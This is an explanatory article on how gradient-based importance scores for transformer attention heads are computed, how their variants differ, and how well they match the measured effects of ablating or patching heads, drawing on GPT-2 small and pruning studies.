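# Gradient-based importance scores for attention heads, and what their contrastive versions measure

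## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to locate its function?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A transformer has from about a hundred to several thousand heads, and each one carries information from some positions in a text to others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations trained networks perform, often want to know which heads are responsible for a particular behaviour, such as answering from a document or picking the right name to end a sentence. A gradient-based importance score is a quick way to look for them. It estimates, for all heads at once, how much the model's error would change if a head's contribution grew or shrank a little. Many studies then subtract one such score from another, hoping to remove the heads that matter for everything. What we can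 conclude from a high score depends on what a head does while the model runs and on what people mean by a head's function.

### One prompt through the model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. Below, "Mary" is the target, the answer to explain, and "John" is the foil, the alternative to compare it with.

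The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A layer consists of a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so only the heads can carry information about "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

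Take one head at the last position, "to", and call that position i. The head multiplies the running state there by a learned matrix to get a query vector, q(i). From the running state at each position j up to and including i, two further matrices produce a key, k(j), and a value, v(j). The better the query matches a key, the more of that position's value goes into the result:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

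A(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights a(i, j) that sum to 1. When researchers say that a head "attends" to a token, they mean only that the token's weight is large. The head's output, A(i), is a mixture of value vectors in these proportions. If the weight on "Mary" is 0.6, the value vector from that position makes up six tenths of the mixture.

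The layer then stacks the outputs of its heads and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own block O of the matrix and adding up the results:

new x(i) = old x(i) + O₁A₁(i) + O₂A₂(i) + … + O₁₂A₁₂(i)

where x is the running state (the formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each layer). It makes sense to speak of one head's contribution because that contribution is a separate term in a sum.

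After the last layer, a final matrix converts the running state at "to" into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because softmax exponentiates, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the right name can be far more likely than the wrong one even when other words have half the probability.

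The cross-entropy loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the target's probability. It is 0 when the target has probability 1, and 0.71 when it has probability 0.49. For an answer several tokens long, the loss is the average over its tokens.

A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one number inside the model changes. For the logit of "Mary", it equals the probability of "Mary" minus 1, so at a probability of 0.49 it is −0.51. Raising that logit by 0.1 should then lower the loss by about 0.051, and the exact fall is 0.050. For an increase of 5, the same rate predicts a fall of 2.55, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.71 and can't go below zero. Gradients are reliable for small changes but can be badly off for large ones, and removing a head may be a large one. They are useful because a single backward pass, which applies the chain rule from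 the loss back through the layers, gives the gradient for every number the model computed, including every entry of every head output. The importance score multiplies a head's output by its gradient.

### What makes a head "functional"

People call a head functional when they can state an operation it performs: which tokens it attends to, under what conditions, and what it then adds to the running state. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists several kinds of functional heads from earlier work. Induction heads use matching and copying to complete a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Copy-suppression heads make the model less likely to predict a token that has already appeared.

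Wang and colleagues found three Name Mover Heads that act at the final position of the sentence about the drink. These heads attend to an earlier name and copy it into the prediction. They attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of heads in earlier layers. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use that signal to lower the Name Movers' attention to "John". Together, these heads carry out a procedure that a person could write down: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the remaining one.

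The other example comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head counts as retrieving a token if, when the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the hidden sentence. This definition describes what a head does without referring to the loss. Only an intervention can settle whether the answer needs the head.

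### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures how the answer changes. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the originals but contained three unrelated names, so the average could preserve the information that a head outputs a name, but not which name.

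An ablation targets a particular head only if it acts before the output matrix mixes the heads together, and this is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited some existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's result after the mixing. Huang compared this with zeroing A itself in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model has to complete a repeated sequence of four words. The effects of the two ablations had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

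Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output of the same head on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the experimenter stores the head outputs. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but inserts one head's stored output from the clean run. If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the patch is

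(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives +3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.8. Patching the head has then closed a tenth of the gap.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting a corrupted output into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean output tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean output was necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, and restoring only one is not enough to bring it back.

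An advantage of patching over ablation is that the experimenter chooses what differs between the prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies components that handle the person, but not those that register only that the answer should be a country. But a patching result is always relative to a pair of prompts, and a head can seem to play no role simply because nothing it responds to has changed.

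### Three claims about a head

Reports that call an attention head "important" tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the output depends on the head, that the head shifts the output toward one answer over another, and that the head performs an identifiable operation.

An ablation most directly tests whether the model depends on a head, which is a weak claim. The loss may rise because the head copied "Mary", because it signalled that some name comes next, or because later layers work badly without its output. Many heads matter in this loose sense. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ablated heads in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, while the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records. As a check, Saha Roy ran the same procedure at positions in ordinary prose where the model had no decision to make, using a random letter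 in place of the answer. The procedure still classified 309 of the 1,600 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one.

Ablating a head can also have little effect even when the head normally matters, because other heads may compensate. Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers, the heads that normally write the answer, at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, took over.

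A model's preference between two answers is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the foil's. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally leaves this difference unchanged, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. They also warn that the difference can grow because the foil's logit fell, as it will when a patch indiscriminately damages a model that was confident in the wrong answer. The sign of a head's effect also matters. Two heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues named Negative Name Movers, attend to names and reduce their logits, lowering the logit difference. A measure that ignores sign would list them with the Name Movers, which raise it.

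Even a clear preference for the target doesn't establish what operation a head performs. S-Inhibition Heads also push the model towards "Mary", and corrupting their signal to the Name Movers significantly reduces the logit difference, but they attend mainly to the second "John" and do not copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore used a different kind of evidence to show that the Name Movers do copy. The more a Name Mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). They also passed names through the heads' value and output matrices, simulating perfect attention, and found the input name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with below 20% for an average head.

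It is also hard to describe the operation a head performs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads come to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, compared models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. It reports that the relevant heads in the smaller model were much less robust to changes in word position or part of speech. Those heads may be doing something simpler that happens to help with disambiguation, in which case "disambiguation head" would be the wrong name for them. The induction heads in GPT-2 small raise a similar problem. In the Mary and John sentence, their output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John", whereas in the original account of such heads it serves to predict the next token of a repeated pattern.

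Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives a clear recent example of a head that passes several tests for a function without being shown to perform it. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating a selected set of five heads damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring the leading head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Task information was also readable from the selected heads. These results suggested that the leading head encodes which operation to perform. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had carried over something broad about the source prompt, with no sign of a portable instruction to add.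 Such an instruction may still exist in some head, since the full test covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task. But the results show that dependence, readable information and successful repair are not enough, even together, to establish which operation a head performs.

### Why anyone wants a cheap score

Intervening on every head would give more direct evidence, and it is feasible for a small model, but a large model requires many more runs. Huang ran the whole GPT-2 small study, with all 144 heads, in under three and a half minutes on one Apple processor. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 40 layers with 40 query heads each for Qwen3-14B, or 1,600 heads in total. (Groups of heads share their keys and values, but each head has its own queries, and so its own attention weights and output.) Every head needs its own run on every prompt. With the 500 prompts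 over which Zhang and Nanda averaged their name experiments, that is 800,000 patched runs for one behaviour and one choice of corrupted prompt. Testing heads two at a time, which is one way to catch backups, would involve about 1.28 million pairs on each prompt.

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, had the same problem with OPT-66B, a Meta model with 4,608 heads. They judged it infeasible to remove the heads one by one, so they used a gradient score, which needs one forward and one backward pass per example regardless of the number of heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, similarly reduce the computation needed for patching. They estimate the effect of every component on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass, then patch the highest-ranked components directly to remove false positives.

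Saha Roy worked the same way on Qwen3-14B, with prompts of about 106,000 tokens, where each extra run takes a lot of compute. Saha Roy used one backward pass to screen all 1,600 heads, then ran exact ablations only on the top 40 at each decision and on a short running list of heads that had ranked high overall. Saha Roy describes the screen as "only moderately faithful" to the exact effects, and so judged every final set of heads by direct intervention.

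## How is the gradient-based importance score computed?

The gradient score for attention heads comes from work on pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting its least necessary parts. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) wanted to know which heads they could delete from a translation model and from BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying sentences. They attached an imaginary multiplier, or gate, to each head and measured how fast the loss changes as the gate's value changes.

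### From a gate to a formula

The gate on one head, ξ, multiplies the head's contribution to the running state, so the contribution at position i becomes ξ·O·A(i), with the same ξ at every position. At ξ = 1 the model runs as usual, and at ξ = 0 the head contributes nothing. Michel and colleagues first allowed only these two values, to ablate heads. Taking a derivative requires letting ξ vary continuously.

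Call the gated output B(i) = ξA(i). The gate can affect the loss L only through B, so the chain rule adds up one term for each entry k of the output at each position i:

∂L/∂ξ = Σᵢ Σₖ ∂L/∂Bₖ(i) · ∂Bₖ(i)/∂ξ = Σᵢ Σₖ ∂L/∂Bₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

At ξ = 1, B equals A, and the inner sum is an inner product of two vectors:

s = Σᵢ A(i) · ∂L/∂A(i)

This is the signed score of the head on one example. A negative value means that strengthening the head slightly would lower the loss, so the head is helping on that example. The importance score is the average size of s over a dataset:

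I = average over examples x of |s(x)|

Michel and colleagues include the output block O in the head's output and Bansal and colleagues do not, but the result is the same, because O only moves from one side of the inner product to the other. Multiplying each attention weight a(i, j) by its gradient and summing the products also gives s, since scaling all of a head's attention weights by ξ scales its output by ξ.

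### What the signed score estimates

The derivative at ξ = 1 gives a straight-line prediction of the loss at ξ = 0:

L(0) ≈ L(1) − s

The estimated change in the loss from setting the head to zero is therefore −s. If s is −0.4, removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.4. This estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which leaves out the curvature of the loss.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had already used this approximation on image networks. They scored feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's filters produce from an image. The exact procedure, which they called the oracle, removes each map in turn and records the change in loss. This takes 4,224 removals for VGG-16, a standard network. They instead estimated the change from the product of a map's values and their gradients.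 They dropped the curvature term mainly because it takes a lot of computation.

The first-order term seems an odd basis for a method because a head's signed scores must average to zero over the training data if training has reached a minimum of the average loss. Scaling a head's output by ξ has the same effect as scaling its block O by ξ, and training adjusts O, so at a minimum no rescaling of O can lower the average loss. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method published by LeCun, Denker and Solla in 1990, treats the first-order term as zero and relies on the second-order term.

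Molchanov and colleagues answered that the individual scores are not zero even when their average is. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. On data like the training data, the importance score therefore mainly measures how much a head's effect on the loss varies between examples, and gives little information about how much removing the head would raise the loss on average. On a narrow task the average can be well away from zero, because training minimised the loss over all the training data, not over that task alone.

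In their experiments, pruning by the absolute change in loss preserved accuracy better than pruning by the signed change. Their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute scores as the first-order method, although they note that a better implementation might take only 50% longer. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Molchanov and colleagues later compared first- and second-order estimates on small image networks, found that both correlated well with the exact effect of removal, and kept the first-order estimate because it needs less computation.

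### The calculation step by step

For a language model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the examples and the tokens whose loss counts. Bansal and colleagues feed the model a prompt followed by its answer, and count only the answer tokens.
2. Run the model forward and store every head's output A(i) at every position, before the output matrix mixes the heads.
3. Compute the loss and run the backward pass, which gives ∂L/∂A(i) for each stored output. Leave the model's weights as they are.
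4. For each head, multiply the output by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products over all entries and positions. The total is the signed score for this example.
5. Take the absolute value.
6. Repeat for the other examples and average.
7. Optionally, divide each head's score by a measure of the size of all the scores in its layer.

The sum in step 4 includes positions in the prompt, even though the loss is computed on the answer, because a head may act early in the text. For instance, the Duplicate Token Heads in GPT-2 small act at the second "John", before the model predicts "Mary". Scoring each example takes about as much computation as a training step.

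Steps 4 and 5 can go wrong when the software processes several examples at once, as it usually does. The code can still compute one signed score per example from the stored outputs, which keep a separate row for each example. But if the whole batch shares a single gate variable per head, the backward pass returns only the sum of the signed scores, so the code can't take the absolute value of each one. Giving each example its own gate avoids the problem.

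### An example with two heads

Take a head P with a two-dimensional output at a single position, and two data points.

On the first, A = (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2). The signed score is 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.4.

On the second, A = (1, −2) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), so the signed score is 1 × 0.2 + (−2) × (−0.1) = +0.4.

Removing P should raise the loss by about 0.4 on the first data point and lower it by about 0.4 on the second. The signed scores average to zero, which would make P look irrelevant, but their absolute values average to 0.4. Michel and colleagues found taking the absolute value "crucial" for this reason.

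Now add a head Q whose output is (0.1, 0.1) and whose gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) on both data points, so that its signed score is −0.1 each time. Which of the two heads comes out on top depends on the details of the calculation:

| Calculation | Head P | Head Q | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value for each example, then average (the importance score) | 0.40 | 0.10 | P |
| Average with the signs kept | 0 | −0.10 | Q |
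| Sum over both examples, then absolute value, then divide by two | 0 | 0.10 | Q |
| Length of the gradient alone, averaged | 0.29 | 0.71 | Q |
| Absolute value of each separate product, then sum, then average | 0.60 | 0.10 | P |

### Variants that share the name

Each of these calculations, or a close variant, appears in papers that cite Michel and colleagues, so a reader can't tell from the name "importance score" what a paper computed.

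*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for reducing made-up answers, gives the score as the average of |∂L/∂A|, without the factor A. It cites Michel and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues, who both multiply by the head's output, so the printed equation may be only a slip, and the code may well compute the usual score. Taken literally, the equation has a vector inside the absolute value and doesn't specify how to turn it into one number. It also no longer estimates the effect of removing a head. Head Q would score high because its gradient is steep, but it writes almost nothing, so deleting it changes little.

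The gradient alone also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a head's value vectors and halving its output block O doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it halves the gradient with respect to A. The product of output and gradient stays the same. If we measure the head's output after O, as Michel and colleagues do, the gradient alone would give every head in a layer the same score. This is because the heads all add their outputs to the same running state, so the gradient with respect to each output is identical.

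JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, print the standard equation but describe a different calculation. For each batch, they multiply outputs by gradients, sum over examples, positions and dimensions, and take the absolute value, apparently in that order. Their wording could also mean that they take the absolute value of each product before summing, as in the last row of the table. That would prevent all cancellation, including the legitimate cancellation within a single inner product, so the score would no longer estimate the effect of removing the head. They believed Michel and colleagues had not released their code, so they wrote their own, but the first footnote of the 2019 paper links to the released code.

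The effect of averaging signed scores before taking the absolute value depends on the batch size. Suppose a head's signed scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the examples are independent. The average over a batch of 100 still has mean μ, but its standard deviation is σ/10. As batches grow, the score approaches the absolute value of μ, so a head with a small, steady effect can rank above one with large effects in both directions. If every head has a mean near zero, as the training argument suggests for training data, the ranking should stay roughly the same, but with more noise.

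That may partly explain why the variant still worked for JadAllah and colleagues. They trained a model with 48 heads on each of 40 tabular datasets and removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads, for 160 comparisons. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of them (72.5%), and random removal did best in 33. The pseudocode in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly takes the absolute value of each gate's gradient once per batch, so gradients from different examples can cancel there too when a batch holds more than one.

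*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately keeps the sign. It studies models that answer questions about images, and computes the derivative for a single next token. It treats heads with negative values as supportive and heads with positive values as potentially harmful, a distinction the importance score can't make. Keeping the sign has no downside for one token, but over a dataset the signed average misses heads like P, which help on some examples and hurt on others. Step 4 already produces a signed score for every example, so it is easy to report both averages.

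As printed in the appendix by Lu and colleagues, this calculation also applies the gates too late. The gates multiply head-sized slices of the layer's result after the output matrix has mixed the heads. Huang found the same error in ablation code. The main method of Lu and colleagues, which amplifies selected heads, acts before the mixing and doesn't have this error.

Normalisation can also change the ranking. Molchanov and colleagues observed that the raw values of some pruning criteria vary in scale with a layer's depth, so they divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. Michel and colleagues did the same. If one layer has two heads with scores of 3 and 4, and another has two with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, both layers end up with 0.6 and 0.8. This preserves the order within each layer but removes the tenfold difference between them.

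Normalising this way also favours heads that stand out from others in their layer. In a layer of 12 heads with equal scores, each gets 0.29 however much the model relies on them, while a head gets nearly 1 if the others in its layer score close to zero. This is reasonable for pruning evenly across layers, but it discards information that is useful for finding the heads behind a behaviour, because the raw scores all estimate changes in the same loss and are in the same units. Lu and colleagues also offer a version that divides by the total over the whole model, which doesn't change the ranking. Bansal and colleagues' formula has no normalisation.

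### What Michel and colleagues did with the score

Michel and colleagues first measured the effect of removing individual heads directly. They removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only 8 removals significantly changed translation quality, and 4 of those 8 improved it. To find out how many heads they could remove together, they ranked all the heads in the model by importance score and removed them in steps of 10% of the total, starting with the lowest scores.

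Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, caused no noticeable loss in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. BERT could lose more heads on other tasks, up to 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 50% for judging grammatical acceptability and for recognising paraphrases. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches, but only 1.9% faster on single examples.

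Ranking heads by the gradient score was faster than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. It also gave better results, which is surprising because the score is an approximation. The gradient score may have done better because the loss responds to small changes that don't affect accuracy, but Michel and colleagues did not test this. The measured effects also came from removing one head at a time, so they did not necessarily predict the effect of removing many.

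The ranking did not help early in training. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller translation model after one or two passes through the training data, performance fell linearly, regardless of the heads' scores. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original translation score.

These experiments mostly test the bottom of the ranking, and they show that low-scoring heads are often safe to delete. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour look at the top instead. JadAllah and colleagues tested the top by removing the highest-scoring heads first, and performance fell significantly further than with random removal. So high scores identify heads that the model depends on, at least in the small models they tested.

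### Newer pruning scores

Recent pruning work changes the score in ways that suit compression and make it harder to interpret. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combine it with attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. Entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token, and largest when every token gets the same weight. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and define

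HIES = α · importance + (1 − α) · (1 − entropy)

with α between 0 and 1, so that a head can earn its place either by affecting the loss or by attending sharply. Their motivation was a sudden drop in accuracy when they pruned BERT by importance alone. In a film review that the pruned model misclassified, some of the deleted heads had attended to the words that carried the sentiment, while some of the surviving ones had attended to uninformative words.

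Choi and colleagues also prove that removing a set of heads raises the average loss by at most the sum of their original importance scores, plus a curvature term that grows with the squared size of the heads' outputs. The importance score is therefore a conservative upper bound on the first-order part of the increase. For head P, the bound is 0.4, while the estimated average change is zero.

They report up to 15.2% better model quality and 2.04 times better stability than with the importance score alone. But they tune α separately for each task and compression level. When α is close to 1, the combined score is almost the same as the importance score, so tuning α gives the combined score an advantage in the comparison. The entropy term also rewards any sharply focused head, including one that always attends to the same uninformative token.

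In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) differentiate the overall size of the model's output instead of the loss, although they note that the loss would also work. They take the gradients with respect to each head's query, key and value matrices, and multiply the lengths of the three gradients to get the head's score. Because the calculation doesn't include a target answer, a high score shows that a head affects how large the output is, but not whether it makes the right answer more likely.

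Because Greedy-Gnorm multiplies the three gradient lengths, it would also be likely to delete a head early if that head puts almost all its attention on one token. The softmax in such a head barely responds to small changes in queries and keys, so two of the three gradients are close to zero and the product is tiny. The head can still carry essential information through its values, which the importance score would reflect. The entropy term of Choi and colleagues would also favour keeping the head.

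Guo and Sheridan also recompute all the scores after every deletion, because removing one head changes the gradients of others, including heads in other layers. When they kept about 20% of BERT's heads, its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of financial text fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. Their method did better than entropy-based and random pruning, but they did not test whether it improves on the score of Michel and colleagues. Their results also don't separate the benefit of recomputing from that of the new formula.

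*Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) tested recomputing directly in a different kind of network, which models the behaviour of atoms. First-order estimates from the intact network became less accurate as pruning went on, and recomputing them at each step brought them closer to the actual changes at high pruning ratios. But the actual changes were about as large either way, so recomputing had not found noticeably better parts to remove. The study kept the method of scoring once, which takes less compute.

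## How closely does the score match the effect of removing or replacing a head?

The importance score estimates how much the loss would change if a head's output were zero. Setting the output to zero and running the model tests this estimate directly. Most published tests are of attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast estimate of activation patching. The importance score is a special case of attribution patching and has the same weaknesses.

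### From removal to replacement

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change that a replacement would make to the head's output. Let A(i) be the output at position i on the original prompt, A′(i) the output on another prompt, and M any number calculated from the logits, such as the loss or the logit difference. The predicted change in M is

Σᵢ (A′(i) − A(i)) · ∂M/∂A(i)

If M is the loss and A′ is zero everywhere, the result is −s, the negative of the signed score. Averaging its absolute value over a dataset gives the importance score. Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, and they list the pruning score of Michel and colleagues as a similar earlier formulation.

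On its first data point, head P from the earlier example outputs (2, 1) and has a loss gradient of (−0.3, 0.2), so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.4. Suppose P outputs (1.8, 1.1) on another prompt. Replacing the original output with this one changes it by only (−0.2, 0.1), so the predicted increase is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Both predictions extrapolate from the same gradient, but removing the head changes its output ten times as much, which makes a large error more likely.

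### Curvature later in the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

actual change − predicted change = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the head's output, A′ − A, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient changes as the output changes. Halving δ halves the prediction but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. The error therefore tends to be a smaller fraction of the effect when δ is small.

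The curvature has to come from later in the network, because a head's output enters the running state through a fixed matrix and an addition, which are both linear. The nonlinear parts are the softmaxes in later heads, the feed-forward networks, the rescaling before each layer and, if M is the loss, the final softmax. Zhang and Wang tested whether a component's own curvature could predict the error, using neurons in the feed-forward networks, whose response is curved. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neurons' own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neurons' own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far larger than the errors without the correction.

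Curvature can make the estimate too high or too low. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the estimate is exactly double the true effect. For an input x = 3, the query is 4x = 12 and the key is 5x = 15. Their product is 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient of the product is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimate of 360. One term of the gradient holds the key fixed and the other holds the query fixed, so the estimate counts the same change twice.

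### A flat gradient that hides a large effect

The opposite error, a large effect with almost no gradient, can happen when a softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all of its weight is on one token. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, for example, act by changing the queries of the Name Movers. Suppose a Name Mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" only. Its weight on "Mary" is

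w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the difference between the names' attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. Suppose also that one S-Inhibition Head contributes 10 to m, everything else contributes −4, and the logit difference is 4w.

With the head in place, m is 6, w is 0.998 and the logit difference is 3.99. Without the head, m is −4, w is 0.018 and the logit difference is 0.07. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 3.92. But the gradient with respect to the head's gate is 4 × 10 × w(1 − w), which is only 0.10 when the gate is at 1. The gradient estimate is about a fortieth of the true effect because the Name Mover attends almost entirely to "Mary", and lowering the gate slightly barely changes that.

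Kramár and colleagues found this kind of failure in the open model Pythia-12B. They looked for false negatives, which are components with a large measured effect but a low estimated rank. Many of the pronounced ones were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. To correct this, they recalculate the softmax exactly with the replaced query or key, and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

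Saturation in a head's own softmax doesn't distort its importance score, because the head's output comes after that softmax. But the output may still act through the softmax of a later head, as in the example, and saturation there can distort the score. The remedy, as Kramár and colleagues define it, applies to replaced queries and keys and doesn't change the estimate for an earlier head's output.

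A poor choice of M can make every gradient zero. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones, is zero before any intervention and can't be negative. The intact model is therefore at a minimum, where all gradients are zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching can't work with KL divergence, although KL divergence is a reasonable measure for direct patching.

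### Effects that cancel

A head can affect the answer directly, by writing to the final running state, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1.00 directly but raises it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, giving 0.99 instead of 0.90, the estimated total is −0.01, which is ten times too small.

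Kramár and colleagues reduce this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates for each component. This takes one backward pass per layer. They illustrate the benefit with three neurons that the ordinary estimate badly underrated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as would happen with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

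The cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the extra passes help less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax correction when scoring attention components over a dataset.

### When other heads compensate

The measured effect of removing a head includes any compensation by the rest of the model. Some of this compensation comes from the rescaling before each layer, which divides the running state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division makes the rest of the state larger. The gradient already includes this response for small changes. Edin and colleagues argue that the response makes heads look less important than they are, and their method treats the size as a constant when calculating gradients.

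The response of the backup heads that take over from missing Name Movers is harder to predict from a gradient. If they hardly respond to a slightly weaker Name Mover but respond strongly to a missing one, the gradient includes the Name Mover's contribution but leaves out most of the compensation. A Name Mover can then have a high score even though removing it has little effect.

Compensation can also happen inside a single softmax. Edin and colleagues consider attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output changes only if both are suppressed. The gradient with respect to either token's attention score is zero, which matches the effect of suppressing that token alone. A more accurate estimate of single interventions wouldn't help, because testing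 one token at a time misses the effect of suppressing both.

One alternative is to measure only a head's direct effect on the logits, ignoring how later layers respond. Kramár and colleagues note that this is easy to compute for every component. However, it misses any head that works through others. A head that acts only at earlier positions in the text has no direct effect on the next word, so the Duplicate Token Heads would score zero.

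### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues made an early comparison of estimated and measured effects, using the connections between components (edges) in a small four-layer model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation also flattens a line of best fit. If theirs is an ordinary least-squares line, a slope of 0.531 with an R² of 0.27 means that the estimated and measured effects were about equally spread out, so the slope is poor evidence of a general overestimate. They did find real overestimates among outlying edges, where the effect levelled off as they gradually changed the original value to the replacement.

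On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges directly. Identifying which edges matter requires less accuracy than measuring how much each one matters.

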